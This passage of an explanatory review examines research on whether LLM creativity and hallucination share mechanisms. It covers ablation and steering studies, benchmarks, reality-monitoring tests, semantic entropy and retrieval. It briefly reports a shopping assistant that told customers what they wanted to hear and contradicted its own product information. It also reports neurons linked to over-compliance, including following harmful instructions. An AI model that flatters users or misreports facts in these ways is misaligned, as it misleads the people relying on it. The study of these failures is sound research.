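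Both scores rose when He and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0. Randomness alone could explain this, because a model that always gives its most likely answer can find at most one accepted answer per question, while one that samples more widely will find more of the accepted answers and more wrong ones. Their definition of creativity also leaves out most of what people mean by the word. Many accepted answers in TriviaQA, one of the two question sets, are alternative names for the same thing, so a model could score as more creative by sometimes writing "Samuel Clemens" instead of "Mark Twain". The researchers acknowledge that their definition is narrow and doesn't fully cover originality.

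They also looked at layers. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and normally only the last one produces the output. He and colleagues took answers from earlier layers as well, and scored each layer by

balance = 0.5 × *C* + 0.5 × (1 − *H*)

where *C* is the creativity score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and *H* is the error rate. The layer they recommend is often an early one, such as layer 8 of 32 in Llama 2 7B and layer 4 of 40 in Llama 2 13B, although layer 30 scored best in Llama 3 8B. They conclude that the last layers make answers more accurate but also more uniform.

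However, a layer can score well on this formula despite many errors. A layer with the most variety (*C* = 1) and 70% wrong answers would score 0.65. A layer with half the variety and 30% wrong answers would score only 0.60, though most people with a trivia question would prefer the second layer. Also, two scores that rise together don't show that the same parts of the network produce both.

### Switching off the parts that matter for stories

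Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* by intervening inside two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. These models keep a long list of numbers for each token, and every layer adds to these numbers. The additions come from attention heads and from feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. The researchers treated each attention head as one component but divided each feed-forward block into quarters, because removing a whole block damaged the models too much.

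They switched off a component by mean ablation, which replaces its output with its average output over many texts, so that it adds the same numbers for every text. This disrupts the later layers less than replacing the output with zeros, because they still receive numbers of the usual size.

Glazer and colleagues ablated one component at a time and measured the effect on two story-writing tests. In one, the model gets three words, such as "petrol", "diesel" and "pump", and must write a story of up to five sentences that uses them but isn't about filling a vehicle at a petrol station. A program calculates a "surprise" score, the average distance in meaning between one sentence and the next. In the other test, the model revises a story to meet between 7 and 39 requirements, and GPT-4 rates the result for creativity. They ranked the components by how far each ablation lowered the scores, combined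 the two rankings, and kept the top ten in each model.

They then ablated each of the ten while the models answered questions from TriviaQA and from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. Several of the ablations raised the share of correct answers on both. As a control, the researchers ablated 200 random components, and the gains they report are well beyond the effects of those ablations. The models' answers stayed about the same length, and the models' ability to predict ordinary text barely changed.

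The control shows that switching off components at random doesn't help. But many of the roughly one thousand components in each model do little on their own, so a random sample contains few influential ones. The ten were chosen because switching them off changed the models' stories the most, so they can be expected to move trivia scores further in either direction. A stricter control would use components that matter equally for some other task, such as summarising. Glazer and colleagues also highlight only those of the ten whose gains exceeded the random range. The results therefore show that some components that matter for stories reduce accuracy, but not that such components generally do.

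### What the ablations corrected

The corrected answers show what kind of error the ablations removed:

| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Where was the 2006 football World Cup held? | Italy | Germany |
| Whom did Ralph Fiennes play in *Schindler's List*? | Oskar Schindler | Amon Göth |
| Which planet has the solar system's largest volcano? | Venus | Mars |
| In which decade was the New Model Army created? | 1645 | 1640s |

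Italy won the 2006 World Cup, and Schindler is the main character of the film. In both cases the model gave something closely associated with the right answer. Ablation can't add facts to a network, so the right answer must already have been available, and the wrong one had displaced it. The last "error" isn't a hallucination, because Parliament did create the army in 1645. It was marked wrong because the question asked for a decade and the scoring accepted only exact matches.

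*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates wrong answers that become right when someone rephrases the question from those that recur however it is phrased. If rephrasing corrects the answer, the model already had the knowledge. The World Cup answer looks like this kind of error. A false citation often doesn't, because if no such paper exists, there is no right answer to recall. The model can avoid the error only by saying that it knows of no such paper, and the trivia tests gave no credit for that. So the ablations show that some components that help with stories also interfere with recall, but not that these components cause the model to invent papers.

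### Steering away from creativity

Glazer and colleagues also used activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's internal activity while it writes. To find a "creativity" direction, they had each model write stories from 50 sets of three words, once told to avoid the obvious story and once given a plain instruction. They averaged the activity at one middle layer over each story, then subtracted the plain stories' average from the creative stories' average to get the direction. They added this direction, multiplied by a number α, while the model answered TriviaQA questions. A positive α pushes the model towards creative writing, and a negative α pushes it away.

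| | α = −2 | No steering | α = +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, correct answers | 54.2% | 50.2% | 44.0% |
| Llama, surprise score of stories | 0.039 | 0.051 | 0.057 |
| Qwen, correct answers | 50.0% | 45.0% | 33.8% |
| Qwen, surprise score of stories | 0.058 | 0.079 | 0.083 |

Steering away from creativity raised accuracy by 4 points in Llama and 5 in Qwen. These gains are better evidence of a shared mechanism than the losses at α = +2, because strong steering in almost any direction can worsen a model's answers but wouldn't normally improve them.

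However, at α = −2, the surprise score fell by about a quarter in both models, while the number of wrong answers fell by less than a tenth. If creative activity were the main source of wrong answers, removing so much of it should have corrected more of them. At some settings in between, surprise and accuracy also did not move together. At α = −1.5, Llama's surprise score was at its lowest, 0.036, but its accuracy was 50.2%, the same as without steering.

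Glazer and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is structural, and that reducing hallucination by targeting creativity-linked components or directions will also reduce creativity somewhat. Their experiments cover only two models of similar size, both far smaller than the leading chatbots. Their conclusion also leaves open the effect of methods that work differently. *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (2025) reports that some of these methods increase divergent thinking and others reduce it.

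Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026) came closest to a replication in *CreativityNeuro*, but they worked in the opposite direction, making six models of 3 to 14 billion parameters more creative and then checking how this affected the models' knowledge. They gave each model pairs of contrasting prompts, such as "Surprise me" and "Be precise", and estimated how much each weight (one of the adjustable numbers in the network) contributed to processing them. Then they increased the weights that mattered for the creative prompts but not for the others.

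The models improved at naming words that are as unrelated as possible, a standard test of divergent thinking. But their accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell by 3.13 points on average. To protect that knowledge, the researchers then avoided changing any weight that also mattered for a sample of MMLU questions. They changed roughly half as many weights, yet accuracy fell by another 0.71 points.

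This agrees with Glazer and colleagues' finding and covers more models. However, increasing weights may harm a network for reasons unrelated to creativity, and Schapiro and colleagues say the entanglement could be an artefact of how they measured importance. Choosing a wrong answer on a multiple-choice test is also very different from inventing a citation.

### Does the "hallucination" direction measure hallucination?

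Glazer and colleagues' most striking figures compare two directions. To get a "hallucination" direction, they had each model answer 500 TriviaQA questions, and subtracted its average activity on correct answers from its average activity on wrong ones. They then calculated the cosine similarity between this direction, *w*, and the creativity direction, *v*:

cos *θ* = (*v* · *w*) / (|*v*| |*w*|)

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. It was 0.74 in Qwen and 0.69 in Llama, or angles of about 42° and 46°. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles.

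A network's activity isn't spread evenly over all those dimensions, so the researchers also used positive and negative film reviews to make a direction that should be unrelated. In Llama, its similarity was reassuringly small, at −0.07 to the creativity direction and −0.13 to the hallucination direction. In Qwen, the figures were −0.46 and −0.39. The sign depends only on which reviews are subtracted from which, so the contrast Glazer and colleagues draw between these negative values and the positive alignment of the other two directions isn't meaningful. Reversing the subtraction would give +0.46 and +0.39. If film reviews can produce that much alignment in Qwen, 0.74 is less remarkable than it looks.

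A more serious problem is that the right and wrong answers came from different questions. The questions that a model gets wrong are mostly harder, so the direction may reflect what hard questions have in common. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) provide evidence for this in *No Answer Needed*. They recorded models' activity after a TriviaQA question, before the model had written any of its answer, and found a direction by the same kind of subtraction. Given one question that the model would get right and one that it would get wrong, this direction ranked them correctly about 76% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 80% for Llama 3.1 8B.

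A program that used only the wording of the questions, not the model's activity, did even better on TriviaQA, at 81% and 85%. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) similarly warns that a question's subject alone roughly predicts whether a model will hallucinate, since models tend to make more errors on some subjects, such as history.

Difficulty is only part of the explanation, because the internal direction worked better than the wording on other kinds of factual question. For Qwen, the direction correctly ranked questions about a city's country 84% of the time, compared with 71% for the wording. Questions that a model answered with "I don't know" also lay at the low end of the direction. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues therefore suggest that the direction measures something like confidence.

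The model's confidence could explain the overlap with creativity without any shared machinery for invention. An instruction to avoid the obvious story forces the model to choose among many continuations, none of them very likely, and a question about an obscure singer may do the same. Both directions might then reflect uncertainty. This is a conjecture, and Glazer and colleagues averaged activity over the answers, which may add information that isn't present before the model answers. But they can't rule it out, because they didn't match the questions for difficulty.

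The objection doesn't affect the ablations or the steering results in the table, which never used the hallucination direction. Glazer and colleagues also found an effect outside trivia. When they used the direction to steer Qwen towards correct answers, Qwen's score on the unrelated-words test fell from 68.1 to 60.7, although Llama's barely changed. The drop is consistent with both a shared mechanism and the confidence explanation, since a more confident model might keep to more predictable words.

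### Scoring invention and error in the same answer

*Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces Whiteboard, a test that scores each answer both for invention that the request allows and for unsupported content. Earlier creativity tests measured how unusual an answer was without checking whether the request allowed it, so a clever repair using the tools listed in the prompt could score the same as a made-up software command. In the study, 79 models from 18 developers answered the same 80 prompts, and a program scored the answers by fixed rules, without a language model as judge.

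In one task, a model writes a short story based on a fact sheet. In "The Fog Market", Otto can identify coins by weight, fog hides the stall signs, and a lost pouch of coins has to be returned to its owner. The model may invent dialogue, small actions and sensory details, but it must keep to the facts on the sheet. One model wrote that Otto recognised the coins by weight as those used at Sima's spice stall, and that Sima knew the owner as a regular customer who buys cumin. Whiteboard flagged both claims, because a coin's weight can show what kind it is but not which stall it came from, and nothing on the sheet indicates that Sima knows the owner.

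In another story, "The Broken Compass", Priya remembers left and right by touch and has to get visitors out of a place with flickering lights and raised cracks in its marble floor. A model had her use the cracks as a map to the exit. This use of the cracks isn't on the sheet, but it relies only on details that are, so the story got a top score for imagination and no penalty for unsupported detail.

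The support check enters the imagination score as a multiplier *g* between 0 and 1:

imagination score = novelty score × *g*

For example, a story with a novelty score of 0.8 and a *g* of 0.25 would get a final score of 0.2. Tang and colleagues also report scores without this multiplier, and a third version that adjusts for hallucination in the same type of task.

Some of the judgments are debatable. In another task, the model had to predict what would happen if footsteps left faint glowing marks for one minute and everything else stayed the same. One answer proposed security systems that detect the glow. Whiteboard gave it the highest possible score for violating the premise, on the grounds that nothing allowed machines to read the marks. But an ordinary camera can record a visible glow, so the proposal could equally be a sensible consequence of the premise.

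### A negative link, and its weak points

Tang and colleagues calculated 189 correlations across the 79 models, comparing seven kinds of imagination with nine kinds of hallucination in all three versions of the scores. After they corrected for the number of tests and controlled for overlapping scoring rules and general capability, 23 correlations remained significant, 22 of them negative. For example, models that wrote more imaginative stories within the fact sheet tended to add fewer unsupported details (a correlation of −0.66). Tang and colleagues conclude that imagination is an "antidote" to hallucination.

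The 22 negative results involve only nine different pairs of imagination and hallucination, out of 63, because the same pair can count once in each version of the scores. Part of the link also comes from how the scores are defined. The strongest correlation, −0.81, is between making good analogies and wrongly carrying facts over from one subject to another, and Whiteboard defines a good analogy as one that avoids this error. Tang and colleagues made sure that the two scores in their main results don't share components, but two separate measures of whether a model stays within the limits of a task will still agree.

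The link also appears on individual prompts. Scores varied enough to test on 55 of the 80 prompts, and all 55 correlations were negative, with a median of −0.63. The overall correlation, which uses each model's average scores, is weaker, at −0.41, although one would normally expect averages to correlate more strongly because averaging removes noise. The link on individual prompts may again arise because a story that ignores its fact sheet can get both a lower imagination score and a higher hallucination score for that single flaw.

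General capability could also explain the negative correlation. Suppose capability had a correlation of 0.6 with imagination and −0.6 with hallucination, and nothing else connected the two. Imagination and hallucination would then have a correlation of about −0.36, because more capable models do better at both. When Tang and colleagues controlled for a stand-in for capability, the overall correlation shrank from −0.41 to −0.09. They reply that their stand-in is partly a measure of imagination, so controlling for it removes some of what they wanted to study, and that the 22 negative results passed the same control. This is a fair defence of the individual pairs, but an overall correlation of −0.09 gives little support to the general claim that more imaginative models hallucinate less.

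Human ratings don't confirm the claim either. Two people rated 6,640 answers for imagination and for unsupported content, without knowing which model had written them. Their ratings agreed reasonably well with the program's scores on each scale. But the correlation between the two scales was only −0.14 across models (95% confidence interval −0.37 to 0.11), so there may be no link. The interval also counts against the idea that more imaginative models hallucinate more, since it allows only a weak positive link.

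The models' imagination scores may have been too similar to show much. Differences between prompts accounted for 74.5% of the variation in these scores, and differences between models for only 0.41%. Of the 1,653 pairs of models with complete results, only 54 differed detectably on imagination.

The raters also judged whether the prompt allowed each piece of unsupported content. They judged that it allowed about a fifth of this content, and the share hardly varied between kinds of hallucination. This result doesn't support the idea, which Sui and colleagues' work on storytelling had encouraged, that some kinds of hallucination are especially valuable.

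### How both results can hold

Imagination and reliability could trade off within every model even if better models have more of both. Similarly, a typist who tries to type faster makes more mistakes, yet fast typists often make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they are more skilled. Glazer and colleagues intervened in a model and measured the same model again, which is like changing one typist's speed. Tang and colleagues compared different models, which is like comparing different typists. Each of their 55 separate correlations compares 79 models on one prompt, so they don't show what would happen if one model became more imaginative.

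The two studies also mean different things by creativity. The surprise score in Glazer and colleagues' story test rises whenever one sentence is far in meaning from the last, whether or not the jump makes sense. Whiteboard counts drift from the given characters and situation as hallucination. A story that wanders off its subject could therefore count as more creative in one study and more hallucinatory in the other. GPT-4's ratings make it less likely that Glazer and colleagues' components merely make stories wander, but the ratings don't check invention against a list of what the prompt allows.

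The two studies also measured different kinds of hallucination. Glazer and colleagues measured failures of factuality, such as wrong trivia answers, and found that pushing two small models towards unusual writing made them worse at recalling facts. Tang and colleagues measured failures of faithfulness, such as details that go beyond a fact sheet. They found that models that are good at inventing within given limits tend to respect those limits, which is partly true by definition. Neither study tested whether a model uses the same mechanism to invent a paper for a novel as it does to invent one for a reading list.

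### An experiment that would decide it

Such a test would need invention and falsehood in the same form. Researchers could ask a model for a made-up paper for a character in a novel, a well-known real paper, and a paper on a subject that nobody has written about. Each answer would consist of an author, a title and a journal, so researchers would no longer be comparing whole stories with one-word replies. The model could decline to name a paper, and the researchers would count correct, false and declined answers separately.

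They would look for components whose ablation makes the novel's papers less original or less fitting, as judged by people who don't know which answers came from the altered model. Then they would check whether the same ablations reduce false citations. For comparison, they would also ablate random components and components that matter just as much for an unrelated task.

Researchers could remove the effect of difficulty by taking the hallucination direction from questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time. Subtracting the model's activity on one answer from its activity on another answer to the same question cancels much of the question's contribution. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) already uses this kind of subtraction to rank two answers to one question.

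They would also have to check that the direction means the same thing in a story as in a factual answer. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that it may not. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, a direction that separated true from false answers could swap the two after the model had played a role in a conversation, though only for questions related to that conversation. The direction changed much less after a story that was clearly fiction.

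Finally, the researchers would train the model to stop giving false citations and check whether the papers it invents for the novel got worse. Tang and colleagues also say that a causal answer requires training that selectively reduces one kind of hallucination or imagination. If the training removed most of the false citations and the novel's papers stayed as inventive, invention and falsehood would be separable in that model, even if their directions looked similar. If every method that reduced false citations also made the novel's papers duller, in both large and small models, the case for a shared mechanism would be strong, though a later method might still separate the two.

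## Whether models can tell what they know from what they make up

Even if the same parts of a model produce both a paper invented for a novel and a false citation, the model could still tell them apart. The human brain uses many of the same parts to see an apple and to imagine one, yet people rarely confuse the two. If a model could similarly distinguish what it learned from what it made up, it could leave out the false citation and still invent the paper for the novel.

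### How people tell what they imagined from what they saw

*Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?* (Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea, 2026) explains why the brain risks confusing imagination with reality. Someone who wonders whether a couch will fit through her front door can picture turning it on its side. This helps only if the imagined couch moves as a real one would, and her brain's knowledge of how things move is in the system she sees with. A separate system for imagining would need a complete copy of that knowledge. Sharing one system avoids the duplication, but activity in it could then mean either that the couch is in the doorway or that she is picturing it there. A language model is in a similar position, because it needs what it learned from real papers to invent a convincing one.

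In 1910 Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to imagine objects on a wall while she secretly projected faint pictures of the same objects there. None of them noticed the pictures. Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, ran a modern version online with about 270 people. Participants imagined stripes tilted one way while they watched flickering noise, and on the last trial faint real stripes slowly appeared. Only that trial counted, because people who learn that real pictures may appear start looking for them. When the real stripes matched the imagined ones, 41% of people said they had seen something real, compared with 25% when the two were at right angles.

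Dijkstra and Fleming conclude that the brain adds the seen and imagined signals together and treats the total as real if it passes a threshold. If people instead explained away whatever they were already imagining, as Perky's result suggests, matching stripes should have been harder to notice. In a second experiment, Dijkstra and Fleming showed no stripes on the last trial, and the people who wrongly reported real ones had also rated their imagery as more vivid.

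Dijkstra then led a brain-scanning study, *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality*, which found that activity in the fusiform gyrus, a region near the temples, reflected the combined strength of what people saw and imagined. This activity also predicted the trials on which they would confuse the two. A second region, the anterior insula, seems to compare this activity with the threshold, according to Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality*. Abnormalities there are associated with schizophrenia, so a badly set threshold might explain some hallucinations. The researchers have not yet shown that stimulating the fusiform gyrus changes what people take to be real.

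The threshold usually works because light reaching the eyes produces a stronger signal than imagination does. A language model that answers from memory has no such external signal, since real and false titles both come from inside the network. Human memory is a closer comparison. *Reality monitoring impairment in schizophrenia reflects specific prefrontal cortex dysfunction* describes a test of it that uses familiar word pairs such as "Bacon and Eggs". People see some pairs in full and complete others from the first letter of the missing word. Later they see only "Bacon" and say whether they saw or imagined the second word. *Monitoring what is real* reports that people more often mistake an imagined word for one they saw than the reverse.

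### A word-pair test for language models

In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) gave a version of this test to six open models: four variants of Google's Gemma 3, with 12 or 27 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4. In each trial, the model received either two words and had to copy the second, or one word and had to supply a second itself. It then had to say whether the second word was "external" or "internal" and rate its confidence from 1 to 6.

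When asked immediately, all six models identified their own words every time. This was easy because the blank they had filled was still just above. They did less well on supplied words, mainly because some models failed to copy them. Gemma 3 12B miscopied 63% of the supplied words when it received all its instructions together.

In a harder version, the models went through 10 or 20 pairs before being asked where the words came from. They then saw only the first word of each pair. On average, they correctly identified 48% of their own words and 66% of the supplied ones. Like people, they mistook their own words for supplied ones more often than the reverse.

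Ranjan and colleagues think this fits Johnson and Raye's theory that perceived items leave richer traces in memory. A simpler explanation is that the models tended to answer "external" regardless of the word. A model that always did so would get every supplied word right and all of its own wrong. When the researchers gave no feedback, the models scored 76% on supplied words and 38% on their own, an average of 57%, not much better than guessing. One Gemma variant called all of its own words external in 376 of 400 runs.

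Llama 3.3 70B did much better. Without feedback, it separated the two sources about as well as an unbiased judge who is right 84% of the time on the shorter lists and 79% on the longer ones. So the other models' near-chance results don't reflect a limit on language models in general.

The models' confidence didn't show which of their judgments were wrong. After the delay, their average confidence in right and wrong judgments differed by only 0.001 points on the six-point scale. When told after each answer whether it was right, Llama 3.3 70B became more accurate on the shorter lists, but it was then usually less confident in its correct judgments than in its wrong ones. With the same feedback, Gemma 3 12B began calling its own words external and supplied words internal more often than not. Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024), in *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*,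 found a related weakness in people, whose confidence doesn't show whether they really saw something.

The "delay" was also unlike human forgetting, because the earlier pairs remained in the conversation and a model could in principle find the right one and see whether it had filled a blank. However, the researchers left the limit on how much text each model receives at the software's default, which may have cut off the start of the longer conversations, including some of the pairs. None of the six models is close to the best available in December 2026.

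Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can avoid hallucination, because knowing who said something doesn't establish whether it is true. For example, a model may give the right opening date for a bridge after a user gives the wrong one. To avoid a false citation, a model needs some sign of whether it learned the title in training or made it up while answering.

### Asking again and comparing the answers

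One possible sign is that invented answers tend to vary. If a model has learned a date well, it should give the same one each time, whereas a guess may change. Farquhar and colleagues turned this into a test for confabulations in their narrow sense of wrong and arbitrary answers. In its simplest form, the method in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* works like this:

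1. Ask the model the same question ten times, with random sampling.
2. Put answers with the same meaning into one group. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a language model can judge. "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer.
3. Calculate the semantic entropy from *p*ᵢ, the share of answers in group *i*:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

4. Treat a high value as a warning.

Suppose six of ten answers about the bridge give June, three give May and one gives October. The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten gave June, however they phrased it, and 2.30 if each gave a different month. When the researchers asked a Llama 2 model what the protein STARD10 does, it described a different function each time, which is the pattern the method is meant to detect.

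In tests on 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one 79% of the time. The figure was only 69% for entropy based on exact wording, because that measure treats a rephrased answer as a new one. Asking the model to judge whether its own answer was true distinguished the right answer from the wrong one 70% of the time. This method worked better with larger models, so it may be more competitive now than it was with the models of 2024.

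Semantic entropy can raise false alarms. One model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as 1998 and sometimes as 1 October 1998. The program put these in separate groups and so flagged a correct answer. It also misses consistent errors, which is a more serious weakness. If a model is asked ten times when a bridge opened and gives May every time, the entropy is 0 even if the bridge opened in June.

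The method also can't distinguish hallucination from invention that the user asked for. If a novelist asks ten times for the name of an imaginary physicist, the model may well give ten different names, and the entropy will be 2.30 even though none of them is an error. The novelist knows she made the physicist up, but a model can be uncertain about an answer without having anything like that knowledge.

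Asking a question repeatedly takes a lot of computation, and a separate program has to compare the answers. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a way to estimate the entropy with less computation. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) estimates it from a model's internal activity with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict one property from that activity. In Llama 2 7B, these probes detected hallucinations better than probes trained directly on whether answers were right, though not as well as methods that used ten times as much computation.

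Langland-Hassan remarks that a model doesn't distinguish its memory from its most likely response. The probes qualify this by showing that a model's internal activity carries some information about how certain it is of an answer, even when the answer reads as smoothly as any other.

### A signal for familiar names

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a more specific signal inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how some features strengthen or weaken others. They found that the model declines to answer by default, because almost any question activates features that lead it to say it doesn't have enough information. If the question is about someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known entity" features suppress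 this default and the model answers. The made-up name Michael Batkin doesn't activate those features strongly enough, so the model says it can't answer.

To test this account, the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features while asking the model about Batkin. The model then answered that he plays chess.

The same thing can happen without interference when a name is familiar but the model has little other information about the person. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. It declined to name a paper by a less well-known researcher. Karpathy's name had activated the familiarity features, which suppressed the tendency to decline. When the researchers strongly suppressed those features, the model eventually declined to name a paper by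 him too.

Familiarity is an indirect cue, like the sensory detail that people use to judge whether a memory is real, and both cues usually work. But here the familiarity is with Karpathy, not the paper. It helps determine whether the model answers before there is a title to judge, so a familiar name can lead to a false title as easily as a true one. A novelist, by contrast, knows that the particular character is invented. The model's error is more like that of the hospital patient who describes spending yesterday at the office, because the office is familiar and nothing marks that particular day as false.

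The evidence comes from a few questions put to one small model, which Anthropic has long since replaced. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the model's normal activity. Activating the features for unfamiliar names wasn't enough to make it decline the question about Jordan, so other parts of the network must also be involved. Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

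### Neurons that predict hallucination

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for hallucination in individual neurons, the units that make up a network's feed-forward blocks. They measured how much each neuron contributed while a model answered TriviaQA questions. For each of six models, they then trained a classifier to predict which answers were false, with a penalty that forced it to use very few neurons. Each classifier needed less than 0.1% of the model's neurons. They also tested the classifiers on other questions, some of them about things that don't exist, such as one asking who makes the medicine "volor pri octacap".

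The table shows how often the classifiers were right for four of the models. The figures in brackets are for classifiers that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

| Model | TriviaQA | Biomedical questions | Things that don't exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6% (65.2%) | 72.0% (61.8%) | 95.9% (58.2%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% (68.4%) | 74.3% (66.9%) | 96.7% (69.6%) |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 78.4% (61.7%) | 75.5% (59.4%) | 91.1% (80.9%) |
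| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1% (56.1%) | 66.0% (52.9%) | 43.1% (50.6%) |

The selected neurons do clearly better than the random ones in almost every case. A notable exception is Llama 3.1 8B, whose selected neurons do worse than random ones in the last column, which matters most for invented citations. The random neurons also often do better than chance, so information about errors must be spread widely through these networks.

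Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activity of the selected neurons by numbers from 0 to 3. Increasing the activity generally made the models more willing to describe a cat's feathers, to abandon a correct answer when the user doubted it, and to follow harmful instructions. The researchers conclude that the neurons encode "over-compliance", a tendency to give users what they ask for even when that is false or unsafe. If so, the neurons indicate that the model is going along with a question, not that it has made up the answer. That is more like the shopping assistant that told customers what they wanted to hear than like imagination. But the neurons also predicted hallucinations in the models before post-training, so learning to please users can't be the whole explanation.

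In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), Cavus, Sabu and colleagues repeated the search in two models with 4 billion parameters each. In Gemma 3 4B, the classifiers ranked a false answer above a true one 81% of the time on TriviaQA, 97% on biomedical questions and 63% on Google searches. The task was easier than usual because the researchers kept only questions the model had got right in all ten attempts or in none.

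The selected neurons turned out not to be special. Of the 22 that the method selected in Gemma across the three question sets, 19 were closely correlated with neurons it had left out, and it picked a partly different set when the researchers resampled the data. Switching off the selected neurons lowered the share of correct TriviaQA answers from 49.6% to 47.2%, while switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. This drop doesn't refute Gao and colleagues' interpretation, although accuracy might be expected to rise if these neurons mainly caused false answers. The scoring counted refusals as wrong, and a less compliant model might have declined some questions it would otherwise have guessed correctly.

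A detector for one subject may also fail on another. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained classifiers on six kinds of task in five small models. The classifiers ranked wrong answers above right ones 78% of the time on the kind of task they were trained on, but only 56% of the time on the others. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination has no universal signature in the network. However, the tasks were very different, including judging the tone of financial news, making moral judgments and finding security flaws in code. Some mistakes on these tasks, such as labeling a neutral sentence as positive, hardly count as inventing a fact. Gao and colleagues' classifiers did carry over from trivia to biomedical questions, which both require models to recall facts.

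All these detectors may partly measure how hard a question is, as the hallucination direction in the creativity experiments probably did. If so, a detector could give a useful warning without measuring anything about how the model produced the answer.

### What models express

Most chatbot users can't inspect the model's neurons and have to rely on its output. Ranjan and colleagues, summarising earlier research, write that frontier models judge their own knowledge better than chance, but with limited precision and in ways that depend on the context. They also cite Kumaran and colleagues (2026), who found that models favour answers they have already given but react too strongly when contradicted. A model's stated confidence can therefore change for reasons unrelated to whether the answer is true.

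The internal detectors suggest that models often have some information about their errors that their answers leave out. This fits poorly with the view that models simply confabulate, which implies that they have no such information. It fits the scoring account better, because scoring that doesn't penalize guessing does little to train a model to act on faint signs of doubt. Developers can try to change this by training a model to use such signals or by steering its internal activity directly.

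The questions a model declines to answer can indicate what it doesn't know. In Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA results, GPT-5-mini was right on 43% of the questions it chose to answer. Its score when the researchers told it that guessing carried no penalty implies that it was right on only about 9% of the questions it had previously declined, assuming its other answers stayed the same. The model was therefore far more likely to be right on the questions it chose to answer, although it still got more than half of them wrong.

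## Reducing hallucination with outside evidence and checking

A model's own signs of doubt aren't enough for someone who needs a real citation. Developers can instead connect the model to a search engine or a collection of documents, or add a step that checks a draft before the user sees it. Both approaches suit citations well, because anyone with a library catalogue or legal database can check whether a paper or court ruling exists. Checking whether the source supports the sentence that cites it takes much more work.

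### From a question to a cited answer

Retrieval means fetching documents and placing them in the model's input before it answers. Developers at first used it mainly to fill gaps left by pretraining, according to *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025). A developer can also update the documents without retraining the model, and a reader can trace an answer to its source. Li and colleagues also expect retrieval to preserve the model's creativity.

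Suppose a lawyer asks whether a landlord can keep a tenant's deposit because of ordinary wear to a carpet. A typical system works like this:

1. The model turns the question into a search query, such as "security deposit ordinary wear carpet".
2. A search program compares the query with passages from its collection. It may look for the same words, or it may compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Texts about similar things have embeddings that point in similar directions.
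3. The program ranks the passages, for example by cosine similarity, and keeps the best few.
4. It adds them to the model's input, along with the lawyer's question and an instruction to cite a source for each claim.
5. The model writes its answer one token at a time, as usual.

Some systems let the model read the results and search again before it answers.

The added text changes the probabilities of the next token. In the bridge example, a page stating that the bridge opened in June might raise the probability of "June" from 60% to nearly 100%. But the model is still predicting tokens, and nothing in that process forces it to write only what the passages support.

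Retrieval works very well when a single page states the answer. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5-thinking gets 95.1% of SimpleQA questions right with web search. About 3% of SimpleQA's own answers are thought to be faulty, which leaves little room for improvement.

### Where retrieval goes wrong

The search may return the wrong document, such as a passage about deposits and carpets that concerns another state's law or a ruling that a higher court later overturned. A model that repeats the passage accurately will still mislead the lawyer. Fan and colleagues don't count such cases as hallucination, because the error comes from the search.

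A model can also receive the right document and ignore it. The shopping assistant trained to please customers did this when it claimed product features that contradicted its own information. In milder cases, a model may miss one sentence in a long input, or use an outdated fact from its training instead of the one in the document.

The third failure is harder to notice. In an example from the HalluHard project, an answer cites the paper that introduced SimpleQA and says that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The citation is correct, but the paper says nearly the opposite, that "reference answers should not change over time". A reader who follows the citation will find a real paper on the right subject and may well not check whether it supports the claim.

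### Having the model check its own draft

In 2023 researchers at Meta proposed a method called Chain-of-Verification, in which a model questions its own draft. The basic version uses no outside sources. Claude 3.5 Haiku's mistake about Andrej Karpathy can illustrate its four stages. If someone asked a model for two of his papers, the process might go like this:

1. **Draft.** The model names "Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions" and "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks".
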